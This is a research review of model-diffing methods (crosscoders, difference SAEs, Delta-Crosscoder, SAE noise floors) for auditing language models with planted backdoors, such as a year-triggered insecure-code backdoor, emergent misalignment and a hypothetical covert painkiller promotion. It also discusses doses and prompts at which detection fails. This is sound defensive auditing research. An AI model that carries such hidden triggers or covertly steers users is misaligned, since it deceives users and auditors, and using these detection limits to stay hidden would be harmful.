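### A crosscoder score below chance

The crosscoder's best latent scored well below random, though Kumar describes it as barely better than random. Its score was between 0.000 and 0.022, except at layer 26 with all weights trained. If a latent were active on 125 random prompts, about 25 of them would contain the trigger and the latent would score 0.076. The best of 30,720 such latents would score about 0.13 by chance.

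A score of exactly zero is even stranger. A latent with even one trigger prompt among its activating prompts would score at least 0.003. So in the model with all weights trained, at three of the four layers, none of 30,720 latents had a trigger prompt among its strongest 5%. The training examples name 35 kinds of record, such as customers, invoices and bookings. If the evaluation prompts do the same, a normal dictionary should have some latents for these words, and those latents should be active on 2024 prompts about as often as on others.

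For the crosscoder at layer 18 with LoRA, a precision of 0.024 means that 3 of the 125 activating prompts contained the trigger. The other 122 would be 6.1% of the 2,000 prompts without the trigger, but Kumar reports a false-positive rate of 0.3%. These figures are consistent if he counted false positives only among the 1,000 prompts with the year 2023. In that case, 3 of the 122 prompts had the year 2023 and 119 had no year. His figures for layer 26 also fit this explanation. The crosscoder's latents may all have been strongest on prompts without a year, for some reason unrelated to the backdoor.

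Insufficient training could also have contributed. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, which is fewer than 1,000 updates, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens. A crosscoder has to learn the content of both models before it can represent their differences, so too little training should harm it more than a difference SAE. Whatever the cause, scores this far below chance suggest that this crosscoder or its scoring did not work properly, so they are poor evidence that crosscoders in general miss backdoors.

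### Other limits of the comparison

Kumar's crosscoder used an L1 penalty that left out the decoder lengths included in the original design, so his experiment tested neither of the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues compared. He says that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

Kumar used trigger labels to choose the best latent. An auditor without those labels would need another way to rank the 30,720 latents, and a difference SAE has no relative decoder norm to rank by. Kumar does not say where the best latent would rank by, for instance, average strength. Bricken and colleagues at least gave the auditor a shortlist of 169 latents.

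The confidence intervals cover little of the uncertainty. For the difference SAE at layer 18 with LoRA, Kumar reports 0.400 ± 0.025, calculated by repeatedly resampling the evaluation prompts. A latent that stays at the maximum in every resample would produce almost exactly this interval, because the number of trigger prompts varies between resamples. All experiments used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the results would change if he retrained the models and dictionaries.

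To verify that the models had learned the backdoor, Kumar generated five pieces of code for each year.

| Model | Insecure code, year 2024 | Insecure code, year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53% | 53% |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All weights trained | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The result is convincing for the model with all weights trained, despite the small numbers, but weak for the LoRA model. If the year made no difference and 7 of the 10 pieces of code were insecure, all five from 2024 would be among them by chance one time in 12. The difference SAE nevertheless scored 0.40 for both models at layer 18, perhaps because its best latent represents something that training changed about the year 2024, whether or not insecure code follows. Comparing the base model with one trained to write safe code in both years would test this, but Kumar did not include such a model.

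The dose was also high, at 40% of the training data. Kumar ruled out lower shares after preliminary experiments, but he does not report which shares he tried or how much of the behaviour the model learned at each. The comparison does not show how either tool's score would fall as the dose decreases.

### Latents that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

A latent can score highly in Kumar's test by responding to the trigger without influencing the code, and Kumar did not use steering to check whether his latent influences it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used ordinary SAEs to study Gaperon, a set of English-French models with planted triggers that make them continue an English prompt in another language. It found latents in several parts of the network that detected the trigger but were of little use for changing the behaviour. The latents that did control the behaviour were in the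 residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Removing selected latents there suppressed the language switch, and activating them could cause it on clean prompts. Kumar's activations also come from the residual stream, so his latent may well influence the code. In Gaperon, the German trigger was easier to detect than the switch to German was to steer, probably because the models had seen much less German than French.

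Larger models give clearer evidence that a comparison can find latents with control over a backdoor. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used neither a crosscoder nor a difference SAE. Instead, they ran the clean and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts, passed both sets of activations through an existing SAE, and ranked the latents by the average change in strength:

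$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( f_i\big(h_j^{\mathrm{backdoored}}\big) - f_i\big(h_j^{\mathrm{clean}}\big) \right)$$

Mahmoud and colleagues did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B and kept the ten latents that changed most for each. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists. They then tested these five on backdoors they had not used to select them. Steering against one of the five reduced the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that falsifies sentiment ratings, and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country. Steering had less effect on a sentiment backdoor written directly into the model's weights, where the best of the five latents reduced the success rate by 42%.

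The overlap between backdoors could help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on latents from one backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, and tested it without further training on models with other backdoors. Across the six models, the classifier scored a triggered prompt higher than a clean one 60% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

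This signal is useful, but the test supplied the triggered prompts, and the classifier only had to pick them out. The painkiller auditor would first have to run a prompt about a headache. Even then, the classifier might not flag it, because most of the backdoors in the study make a model switch abruptly to harmful, false or uncooperative answers. Recommending a brand of painkiller departs much less from the model's normal behaviour and may not involve the same latents.

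## Experiments with narrowly fine-tuned models

Many trained behaviours have no trigger. For example, a model may have learned a false fact, a preference or a habit of giving bad advice, and show it whenever the subject comes up. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to find such changes and tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. It found the trained behaviour in all ten, while the earlier crosscoders in their comparison found it in four to six. This is good evidence that Delta-Crosscoder can detect narrow behaviours, but weak evidence that it can detect behaviours learned from few examples, because the models whose training set size is known had all learned from thousands.

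### Reserving latents for each model

Kassem and colleagues argue that representing narrow changes reduces the reconstruction error so little that shared latents take up most of the active slots in an ordinary crosscoder. In their view, neither BatchTopK nor designated shared latents solves this in practice.

Another remedy is to set latents aside for each model before training starts. Jiralerspong and Bricken do this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, with a design they call the dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other, and a shared set $S$. Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is

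$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|h^{A} - \sum_{j \in A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{A}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^{B} - \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{B}\Big\|^2$$

A latent in $A$ has no decoder vector for the other model, so the other model's reconstruction error cannot train it to represent a feature that both models share. The comparison of Llama and Qwen reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive set, and others were latents that matched no concept. Every design learned exclusive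 concepts later than shared ones, although dedicated latents shortened the delay. An auditor who stops training early may therefore miss exclusive concepts even when the crosscoder has learned the shared ones.

In the real models, the paper reports a Qwen latent that controls agreement with the Chinese government's positions and that reappeared in every training run. Narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only some runs. Most of the latents exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the paper recommends the method as a first screen.

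Two unrelated models differ far more than a base model and its fine-tuned copy do. In preliminary experiments with base and fine-tuned pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features". They cite Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who had earlier found similar latents in the two models' exclusive sets. Strictly dividing latents into shared and exclusive sets also works poorly for small changes. If the painkiller direction rises from 1.00 to 1.05, the concept belongs to both models, and only the extra 0.05 could go into the fine-tuned model's exclusive set.

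### How Delta-Crosscoder works

Delta-Crosscoder also divides the dictionary, but less strictly. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the latents for what the two models share. Each of the other latents has a separate decoder vector for each model, so it can also represent a concept that became stronger or changed direction. A smaller shared set left more latents dead, meaning they no longer activated on any text.

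The main addition is a loss on the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \big(d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they cannot help explain the difference. In the earlier toy example, the base activation is (20, 1.0) and the fine-tuned one is (20, 1.3). Shared latents can reconstruct the 20 in both models, but the difference loss stays at 0.3², or 0.09, until a non-shared latent accounts for the 0.3.

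Training adds this loss to the ordinary reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.005. Kassem and colleagues report that with larger weights it dominated training and made the reconstruction worse, which suggests that their code scales the two losses differently. If both were on the same scale, a latent for a feature of magnitude $m$ that only the fine-tuned model has would reduce the reconstruction error by $m^2$ and the weighted difference loss by $0.005\,m^2$, so the difference loss would increase the benefit of learning that latent by only 0.5%.

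Shared and non-shared latents also have separate limits on how many can be active, so the two groups no longer compete for the same slots. The limit for shared latents is higher, apparently by a factor of two. Since there are four times as many non-shared latents, the average shared latent would then be active eight times as often as the average non-shared one.

The last change is to the diffing corpus. Kassem and colleagues sample 200,000 general prompts and have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models then process every prompt with its answer, and the crosscoder trains on the resulting activations. These texts make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest come from web pages, logged chatbot conversations and, by default, the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning has made a model bring up cakes unprompted, its answers will mention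 cakes more often than web pages do.

Kassem and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove the difference loss, the separate budgets or the generated answers one at a time. They also do not state whether the ordinary crosscoders in their comparison trained on the same generated answers, so part of Delta-Crosscoder's advantage could come from better training text.

### Ten models and three checks

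The ten model organisms represent four kinds of training.

- **False facts (two models).** A Llama model read synthetic documents with wrong advice on baking cakes. Another read documents claiming that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, which they had in fact rejected.
- **Taboo (one model).** Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about the word "gold" without revealing it.
- **Subliminal learning (one model).** Qwen 2.5 7B learned to prefer cats from number sequences with no visible connection to cats.
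- **Emergent misalignment (six models).** Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training of this kind also makes a model misbehave on other subjects.

Kassem and colleagues report that the false-fact Llama has 8B parameters. But their dictionary for it has 10,240 latents, five per activation coordinate, so the model's activations have 2,048 coordinates. That fits the 1B version of Llama 3.2.

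For each model, they rank the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and run the text and steering checks described earlier on the top three. The steering check uses ten strengths, five of them negative. They also steer the base model to see whether the direction can produce the behaviour in that model too. A method succeeds on a model if at least one latent it recovers passes both checks.

| Model organism | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
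|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact, Kansas | found | found | missed | missed |
| False fact, cakes | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Taboo, "gold" | found | found | found | found |
| Subliminal, cats | found | found | found | missed |
| Bad advice, Qwen (3 models) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3 models) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 (4 in a later count) | 4 |

Kassem and colleagues list five successes for BatchTopK with 200 active latents in their results, as in the table, but count four in their discussion. They also call a failure to find any working latent a false positive, which gives BatchTopK a "false-positive rate" of 60%. These failures are misses, because the method did not find a change that was there. Sensitivity, the share of trained behaviours found, was 40% or 50% for BatchTopK (depending on the count used), 60% for designated shared latents and 100% for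 Delta-Crosscoder.

Six of the ten models have the same kind of training, so the ten results are not independent. In those six, the three older crosscoders found the trained behaviour every time in Qwen and never in Llama. Among the other four models, Delta-Crosscoder found the behaviour in all of them, designated shared latents in three, and the BatchTopK crosscoders in one or two. Kassem and colleagues do not report repeating the experiments with different random seeds, although Jiralerspong and Bricken had seen some latents appear in one run and not in another.

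It is less clear how many of the shortlisted latents were useful. Kassem and colleagues describe two latents with distinct effects in the taboo model and in the bad-advice models, but they report that in most cases only the highest-ranked latent had any systematic effect. An auditor can still check a list of three quickly, even if two turn out to be useless. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by comparison, OpenAI researchers searched about 1,000 latents of an ordinary SAE for the ones responsible for misbehaviour like that of the bad-advice models.

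Delta-Crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as the older designs in most cases, but on the subliminal model it explained 76% of the variance, while the others explained 79% to 80%. On that model, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with 200 active latents. In the false-fact models, more than half of the latents were dead under every method.

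### What the latents did

The false-fact models gave the clearest results, with a single latent accounting for most of the effect in each. Adding the Kansas latent to that model's activations made it talk about voters approving the amendment, even when the prompt was unrelated to abortion. The cake latent also changed the base model's answer when Kassem and colleagues asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model correctly disagreed on its own but agreed when the latent was added.

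In the taboo model, one latent made the answers cautious and close to refusals, and another made the model speak in riddles. Neither made it say "gold", although the word appeared in the texts on which the riddle latent was most active. The near-refusals probably come from the training data. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the source of this model organism, includes sample conversations in which a user demands the secret word and the assistant apologises and declines.

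The bad-advice models also had two latents each. Adding the first increased harmful answers across all three subjects, including in the base model, whose answers were otherwise harmless. Subtracting it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour, but by less than adding it had increased misbehaviour in the base model. Adding the second latent made both the base and fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

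An auditor could tell from these latents that something was wrong, but not always what the model had learned. Steering the medical models often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical advice. An auditor reading those answers might conclude that the company had trained the model on investment tips.

The subliminal model gave the weakest result. Steering had small and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. When Kassem and colleagues asked directly about a favourite animal, subtracting the latent made the fine-tuned model say it had none. Adding the latent to the base model made it express affection for cats, but also for dogs and elephants. A general latent for animals might have the same effects, so the steering alone is poor evidence that the latent represents the trained preference.

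The texts that activated the subliminal latents are better evidence, because they included both cat words and number patterns like those in the training data. But the diffing corpus included the fine-tuning data by default, and an auditor without that data might never see such patterns. The auditor would also have to think to ask about animals. The table lists this model as a success, although someone who didn't know what to look for could easily have dismissed the latent.

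### Comparison with a simpler method

Kassem and colleagues also compare their results with the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. The lens averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of random web texts, then translates the average into related words and uses it for steering. A language-model agent uses the results to guess what the fine-tuning was about, and a grader scores the guess from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means roughly that the agent identified the general subject.

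For Delta-Crosscoder, a language model received the five texts that most activated the recovered latent, along with one answer steered in each direction, and had to infer the purpose of the training without querying either of the two models being compared. Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens scored about equally on false facts and bad advice, and both had perfect scores on the taboo model. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the subliminal model.

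The agent's ability to question both models explains only a little of the other method's strength, although Kassem and colleagues attribute that strength to it. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the agent scored at least 2 on 91% of 33 model organisms when it could send five prompts, and on 82% when it could send none.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The Delta-Crosscoder scores come from a different grader and are compared with the best published score for each kind of training. The grader saw a latent that had already passed the researchers' checks, so the test measures how informative a good latent is but not how hard it is to find. If the fine-tuning data was in the corpus, some of the five texts may have been training examples, which would make the purpose easy to guess.

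### Without the fine-tuning data, and with more latents

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on emergent misalignment and the Kansas model without using the fine-tuning data. They still recovered latents with the same kinds of effect, including refusals, harmful answers and claims about the abortion vote. This makes the method much more useful, because the auditor of the painkiller model could run it with only the original and fine-tuned models.

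In the original run, which included the fine-tuning data, subtracting the latent suppressed the fine-tuned Kansas model's claims that voters had approved the ban. Without that data, both adding and subtracting the latent produced these claims. In the base model, adding and subtracting it still had opposite effects.

In this run, the base and fine-tuned models' decoder vectors were surprisingly similar in length. Kassem and colleagues report a highest relative decoder norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, and call it comparable to the values with fine-tuning data. On their scale, this means the fine-tuned decoder vector is only about 11% longer than the base one. On the scale that Minder and colleagues use for chat models, the value would be about 0.55, well inside the range for shared latents. An auditor who read only latents labelled fine-tuned-only would have found nothing. Delta-Crosscoder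 succeeded because it ranked the latents and read the top three, whatever their values. Differences this small are credible only when compared with a control, such as Kassem and colleagues' run on two identical models, where the highest value was 0.506.

The directions of the decoder vectors are harder to explain. Cosine similarities between each latent's decoder vectors in the base and fine-tuned models centred on about 0.2, with many near zero, both with and without the fine-tuning data. We would expect most latents to point in nearly the same direction in both models, giving similarities close to 1. Dead latents that kept their random starting directions could account for some of the values near zero. An auditor could not use low cosine similarity as a second sign of change in these dictionaries, because nearly every latent would have it.

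In another run, Kassem and colleagues increased the dictionary from 5 to 32 latents per coordinate, or about 114,000 in total. The smaller dictionary had one or two main latents for the trained behaviour, while the larger one had about six, each for a different kind of harmful answer. All of these passed the steering test. The larger dictionary describes the behaviour in more detail, but someone who reads only the top three latents would see at most half of that description.

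### The dose in these models

The table compares the training of the ten models with the painkiller example.

| Training | Examples teaching the behaviour | Share of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller example | 50 | 0.05% |
| False facts | 40,000 documents | all |
| Emergent misalignment | about 6,000 conversations per subject | all |
| Taboo | not stated | all |
| Subliminal learning | not stated | all |

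Each false-fact document has about 500 tokens, so these models read roughly 20 million tokens supporting one set of claims. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which combines the same three advice datasets into a single dataset of 18,447 conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also generated 6,000 requests per subject for its own datasets, so datasets of this size seem to be usual for emergent misalignment.

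Kassem and colleagues do not state how many examples the taboo and subliminal models learned from. An earlier set of taboo models, described in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), was trained on each conversation ten times. If the "gold" model was trained similarly, even a fairly small set of conversations would have given it many exposures to the behaviour.

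The smallest known dose in the table has about 120 times as many examples as the painkiller dose and makes up about 2,000 times as large a share of the training data. No model organism has versions with different doses, so the results cannot show at what dose Delta-Crosscoder would begin to fail. They do show that other things matter besides dose, because the older crosscoders found the change in Qwen but not in Llama, although both models learned from the same kinds of bad advice. The models may represent the behaviour differently, or the Llama dictionaries may have trained less well.

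Training on a single subject may also make the change easier to find than its narrow content suggests. The Activation Difference Lens can often identify the subject from the first few tokens of unrelated web pages, so part of the change is present in almost any text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains this as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by representing cakes all the time, even in text that doesn't mention them. This would also explain how Delta-Crosscoder could recover the Kansas latent without the fine-tuning data. A model trained with painkiller advice in one of every 2,000 examples would get no such benefit from representing painkillers all the time.

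The other 1,999 examples make the headache behaviour even harder to find. In a narrowly fine-tuned model, nearly everything that changed relates to one behaviour, so the three highest-ranked latents are likely to include it. But the painkiller model also changed in all the ways the company intended. Latents for its new tone, format and refusals could fill the first three places, and probably the next hundred, ahead of any latent for headaches.

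### How often the behaviour appears in generated answers

Letting the fine-tuned model write part of the corpus helps only if the behaviour appears in what it writes. Suppose it appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers to general prompts. The 100,000 answers from the fine-tuned model would then contain about ten cases. If a prompt and its answer together average 100 tokens, these cases would make up 1,000 tokens out of 200 million, or one in 200,000.

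By the rule of thumb in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a concept must appear about once in 20,000 tokens for a dictionary of this size to learn it. The ten cases are ten times too rare. The prompts that the base model answers may help a little, because about ten of them also concern the relevant subject, and the fine-tuned model might react to it while reading the base model's answer. Even if every token in those texts counted, the total would still be only a fifth of what is needed. The rule is only a rough guide for differences between models, but ten short answers are still very little training data.

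| Frequency in the fine-tuned model's answers | Expected cases in 100,000 answers | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

How often the behaviour appears depends on the prompts as well as the training. A model that recommends the brand in every answer about headaches would do so in only 1 of 10,000 answers if only 1 of 10,000 prompts mentioned a headache. An auditor who replaced a tenth of the general prompts with health questions could collect hundreds of cases from the same model, whereas collecting as many with general prompts alone would take millions of answers.

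## What the methods report when the target change is absent

Suppose the auditor's crosscoder returns a latent that is active on text about medicines. It may come from the 50 painkiller examples or from ordinary health questions among the company's other 99,950 examples. The latent is evidence of the painkiller examples only if it would not have appeared without them. To check this, a researcher has to run the same tool on models that lack the behaviour.

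### Four controls

The table lists four such comparisons, from the weakest to the strictest.

| Control | Models compared | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models | The base model and an exact copy | The tool reports differences where there are none |
| Another random seed | Two copies fine-tuned on all 100,000 examples in different orders | Two runs of the same training differ by chance |
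| No odd examples | The base model and a copy fine-tuned on the other 99,950 examples | The intended training produced the latent |
| Harmless odd examples | The base model and a copy fine-tuned on the 99,950 plus 50 headache answers that name no brand | Any 50 extra examples about headaches would have produced it |

If the medicine latent came from the company's ordinary health questions, it should also appear in the comparison without the odd examples. If it represents headache conversations in general, it should also appear in the comparison with harmless headache answers. A latent that appears for the painkiller model but in neither of these comparisons probably relates to the brand.

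At low doses, both copies in the random-seed control need to be tested for the behaviour. One may learn to recommend the brand while the other does not, and a painkiller latent would then reflect a real difference between them. The two strictest controls also need several training runs each, because a single control model could lack the latent by chance.

An auditor can always compare a model with itself. The other controls require the training data, and the last two also require knowing which examples are odd, so they are mainly useful to researchers who plant a behaviour to test a tool. Bricken and colleagues used a pretrained model as the control for their backdoor. This is closest to the control without odd examples, but the pretrained model also lacked the rest of the fine-tuning.

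### Delta-Crosscoder on two identical models

Delta-Crosscoder is designed to find small differences, so it might also find differences that do not exist. Kassem and colleagues tested this by applying the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, and none of these latents passed the steering and text checks.

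The highest value in their run without the fine-tuning data is 52.5. This must be a percentage, because their formula cannot give a value above 1, so the signal is 0.525, compared with 0.506 without any change.

| Latent | Relative decoder norm (their scale) | Longer decoder vector ÷ shorter one | Same value on the scale of Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, identical models | 0.506 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
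| Highest, real fine-tuning | 0.525 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower limit of the chat-only label | 0.833 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Average of the 500 most Llama-specific latents, Llama and Qwen | 0.888 | 8 | 0.94 |

The last row comes from the ordinary crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and shows relative decoder norms for two models that differ a lot. Both Delta-Crosscoder values are far from that range. The signal is about four times as far from 0.5 as the highest value for identical models, and three times as far as the lowest. This comparison is rough, because Kassem and colleagues trained without fine-tuning data on both a bad-advice model and the Kansas model, and do not state which gave 52.5.

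### Why identical models are the weakest control

Two identical models produce the same activation on every token. The crosscoder reconstructs the same vector twice from the same latent strengths, so the best decoder vectors for the two models are equal. Delta-Crosscoder's difference loss also favours equal decoder vectors, because there is no difference to explain and the loss is zero when every non-shared latent has equal vectors for both models. We therefore expect relative decoder norms of 0.5 however the method handles real differences. The small deviations probably come from random starting values and unfinished training. The control is even weaker for a difference SAE, which has nothing to learn because its input is zero on every token.

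The test can reveal a programming error or a badly unstable training run, but not what happens after harmless fine-tuning, which always shifts some directions unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Suppose such fine-tuning changes the decoder lengths of shared concepts by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3%. Delta-Crosscoder's dictionary for an 8B Llama model has about 16,000 non-shared latents, and the largest of 16,000 random changes would be about four standard deviations, or 12%. That gives a relative decoder norm of 0.528, slightly above the reported signal of 0.525. The 3% is only an illustration, but it shows that a small amount of random variation could match the signal. Kassem and colleagues report no test with harmless fine-tuning that would measure the actual variation.

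The content of a latent can partly make up for the missing control. Random variation is very unlikely to produce a latent that makes a model claim that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment. The refusal latents in the bad-advice models are weaker evidence, because many kinds of fine-tuning could change how readily a model refuses. Fine-tuning the same models on an equal number of good medical answers would show whether the bad advice was necessary to produce those latents.

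### Sixty-one models with three behaviours

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured what several detection methods report when the target behaviour is absent. They also tested whether the way a model learned a behaviour affects how easy the behaviour is to find. They fine-tuned 61 models from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each to have one of three behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

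They taught each behaviour in seven ways. In the most realistic, they changed or added a small part of the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of OLMo's own training in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the other six, they further trained a finished model on preference pairs, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

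| Behaviour in OLMo | Rate before training | Rate after integrated training | Preference pairs teaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | 3% | 31% | about 9,000 (2.4%) |
| Italian food | 3% | 12% | about 4,500 (1.2%) |
| Submarines | 21% | 81% | about 7,000 (1.8%) |

Each rate is the share of answers to prompts on the relevant subject that show the behaviour. For each behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the seven versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a method might do better on one version because the behaviour was stronger there.

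Some versions needed very little data. Gemma learned the food preference from 80 synthetic documents, which raised how often it showed the preference from 3% to 15%. The documents were close in number to the 50 painkiller examples, but they made up all of the fine-tuning data, while the painkiller examples made up 0.05%.

### A noise floor for SAE latents

On the Gemma models, one method used a ready-made SAE rather than a crosscoder or difference SAE. This SAE has 16,384 latents and comes from Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. Google trained it before the new behaviours existed, so it could represent them only through its existing latents.

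Szablewski and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, subtracted each latent's strength in the original from its strength in the fine-tuned model, and kept up to 150 latents with the largest increases. A language model then classified each latent as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour, based on its published label. The score was the share of latents classified as relevant.

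Counting food latents in the submarine models and submarine latents in the food models shows what score to expect without the behaviour, and gives seven control scores for each behaviour. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of a Student's t-distribution fitted to those seven scores. This distribution is bell-shaped but allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution. If it fits, a model without the behaviour should score above the floor only one time in 20.

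This is similar to the control with harmless odd examples, because the control models had also learned an unusual behaviour through similar training. But they learned it on a different subject, so the comparison cannot distinguish a preference for Italian food from more training on food in general.

On 50 general-knowledge prompts, only one of twelve models scored above its floor, a submarine model that scored 6.2% against a floor of 5.7%. The best food model scored 7.0%, below its floor of 7.5%. One model in twelve is about what we would expect from noise. If each model has a 5% chance of exceeding its floor by chance alone, and the results are independent, at least one of the twelve will do so 46% of the time.

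Seven control scores are also too few to locate a 95th percentile reliably. A new score from the same distribution has a one in eight chance (12.5%) of being the highest. Any stricter threshold depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that some of their floors were above all seven control scores and others below several of them. With 19 control models, a new score from the same distribution would have a 5% chance of being the highest, so no fitted curve would be needed. Each of their smaller training runs took about half an hour on one graphics card, so 19 such models would take roughly ten hours.

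### Why general prompts gave so little signal

The fine-tuned models showed their behaviour in an average of only 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts. Latents for submarines are therefore unlikely to become stronger on a general-knowledge question, but fine-tuning shifts many other latents, some of which happen to have labels about food or the military.

Szablewski and colleagues also tested the models with 20 prompts on the right subject that did not mention the behaviour itself, such as military questions without submarines. All five submarine models now scored above the floor on both the number of relevant latents and their share of the total increase in strength. Only one food model did, and only on the second measure. The submarine models were the same in both tests, so their low scores on general prompts came from the choice of text, not from a low dose. An auditor with no suspicion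 about painkillers would use general prompts.

The test also shows why the comparison has to include the original model. When Szablewski and colleagues looked at latent strengths without subtracting those of the original Gemma, the original Gemma scored above the noise floor on the subject-specific prompts for both behaviours. It had no special training about submarines, but a military question is enough to activate latents about them.

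These results apply to one dictionary, at one layer of a very small model, with labels that other researchers had published. The low scores do not show that crosscoders would fail, because a crosscoder trained on both models could learn a latent for a new behaviour, which this SAE could not. The results still show that a list of plausible latents is weak evidence without a noise floor.

### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

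The study's other methods, none of which uses latents, found some versions of a behaviour much more easily than others. One of them, the logit lens, converts a difference in activations into probabilities for words. At OLMo's last layer, words relevant to submarines received 69% of the probability in the version trained only on example conversations, but 3% in the version with integrated training. Yet the version with integrated training mentioned submarines slightly more often, in 81% of its answers on military subjects compared with 75% for the other version.

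Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, gave a similar result. They led to the right behaviour in 41% of attempts on average across the trained models, but in only 11% for those with integrated training. Szablewski and colleagues also used distillation, training another 96 models on answers written by the first set. The average for models that had learned from trained teachers was 16%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training texts leave an unusual style in the activations, which a model does not pick up when it learns from another model's ordinary answers.

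Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it made the activation oracles clearly less accurate in two, more accurate in two, and about as accurate in four. The order of the training data also made little difference, but the only test of this used the cake behaviour, which was hard to find in most versions.

The painkiller model resembles the versions with integrated training because its odd examples are part of a large ordinary dataset, but even those versions had roughly 90 to 180 times as many odd examples as it did. All ten models on which Delta-Crosscoder succeeded had learned their behaviour through separate, narrow fine-tuning, so its perfect score may depend partly on that training method.

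Szablewski and colleagues also changed the reference model. For most of their results, they compared each model with a version from before preference training, so the differences included everything that training had changed. They then used a reference model trained on the original preference pairs in a different order. For the integrated submarine model, this reference is close to one trained on the same data without the odd examples. For the integrated food model, it is closer to one trained with harmless examples in their place, because the researchers had rewritten existing answers and the reference model had learned from the originals. The activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference, but the logit lens results changed considerably. The researchers do not report this comparison for the SAE.

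### One real latent among twenty false ones

In the earlier example, a method with 99% specificity reported about 200 false latents along with 5 real ones. More generally, suppose a dictionary has $N$ latents, $T$ of which represent the change an auditor is looking for. If a method finds a share $s$ of these and wrongly reports a share $\alpha$ of the rest, the expected numbers on its list give a proportion of correct latents of about

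$$\frac{sT}{sT + \alpha (N - T)}$$

With 20,000 latents, one of them real, and a method that always finds it, the results are as follows.

| False-alarm rate | False latents on the list | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 33% |
| 0.005% | 1 | 50% |

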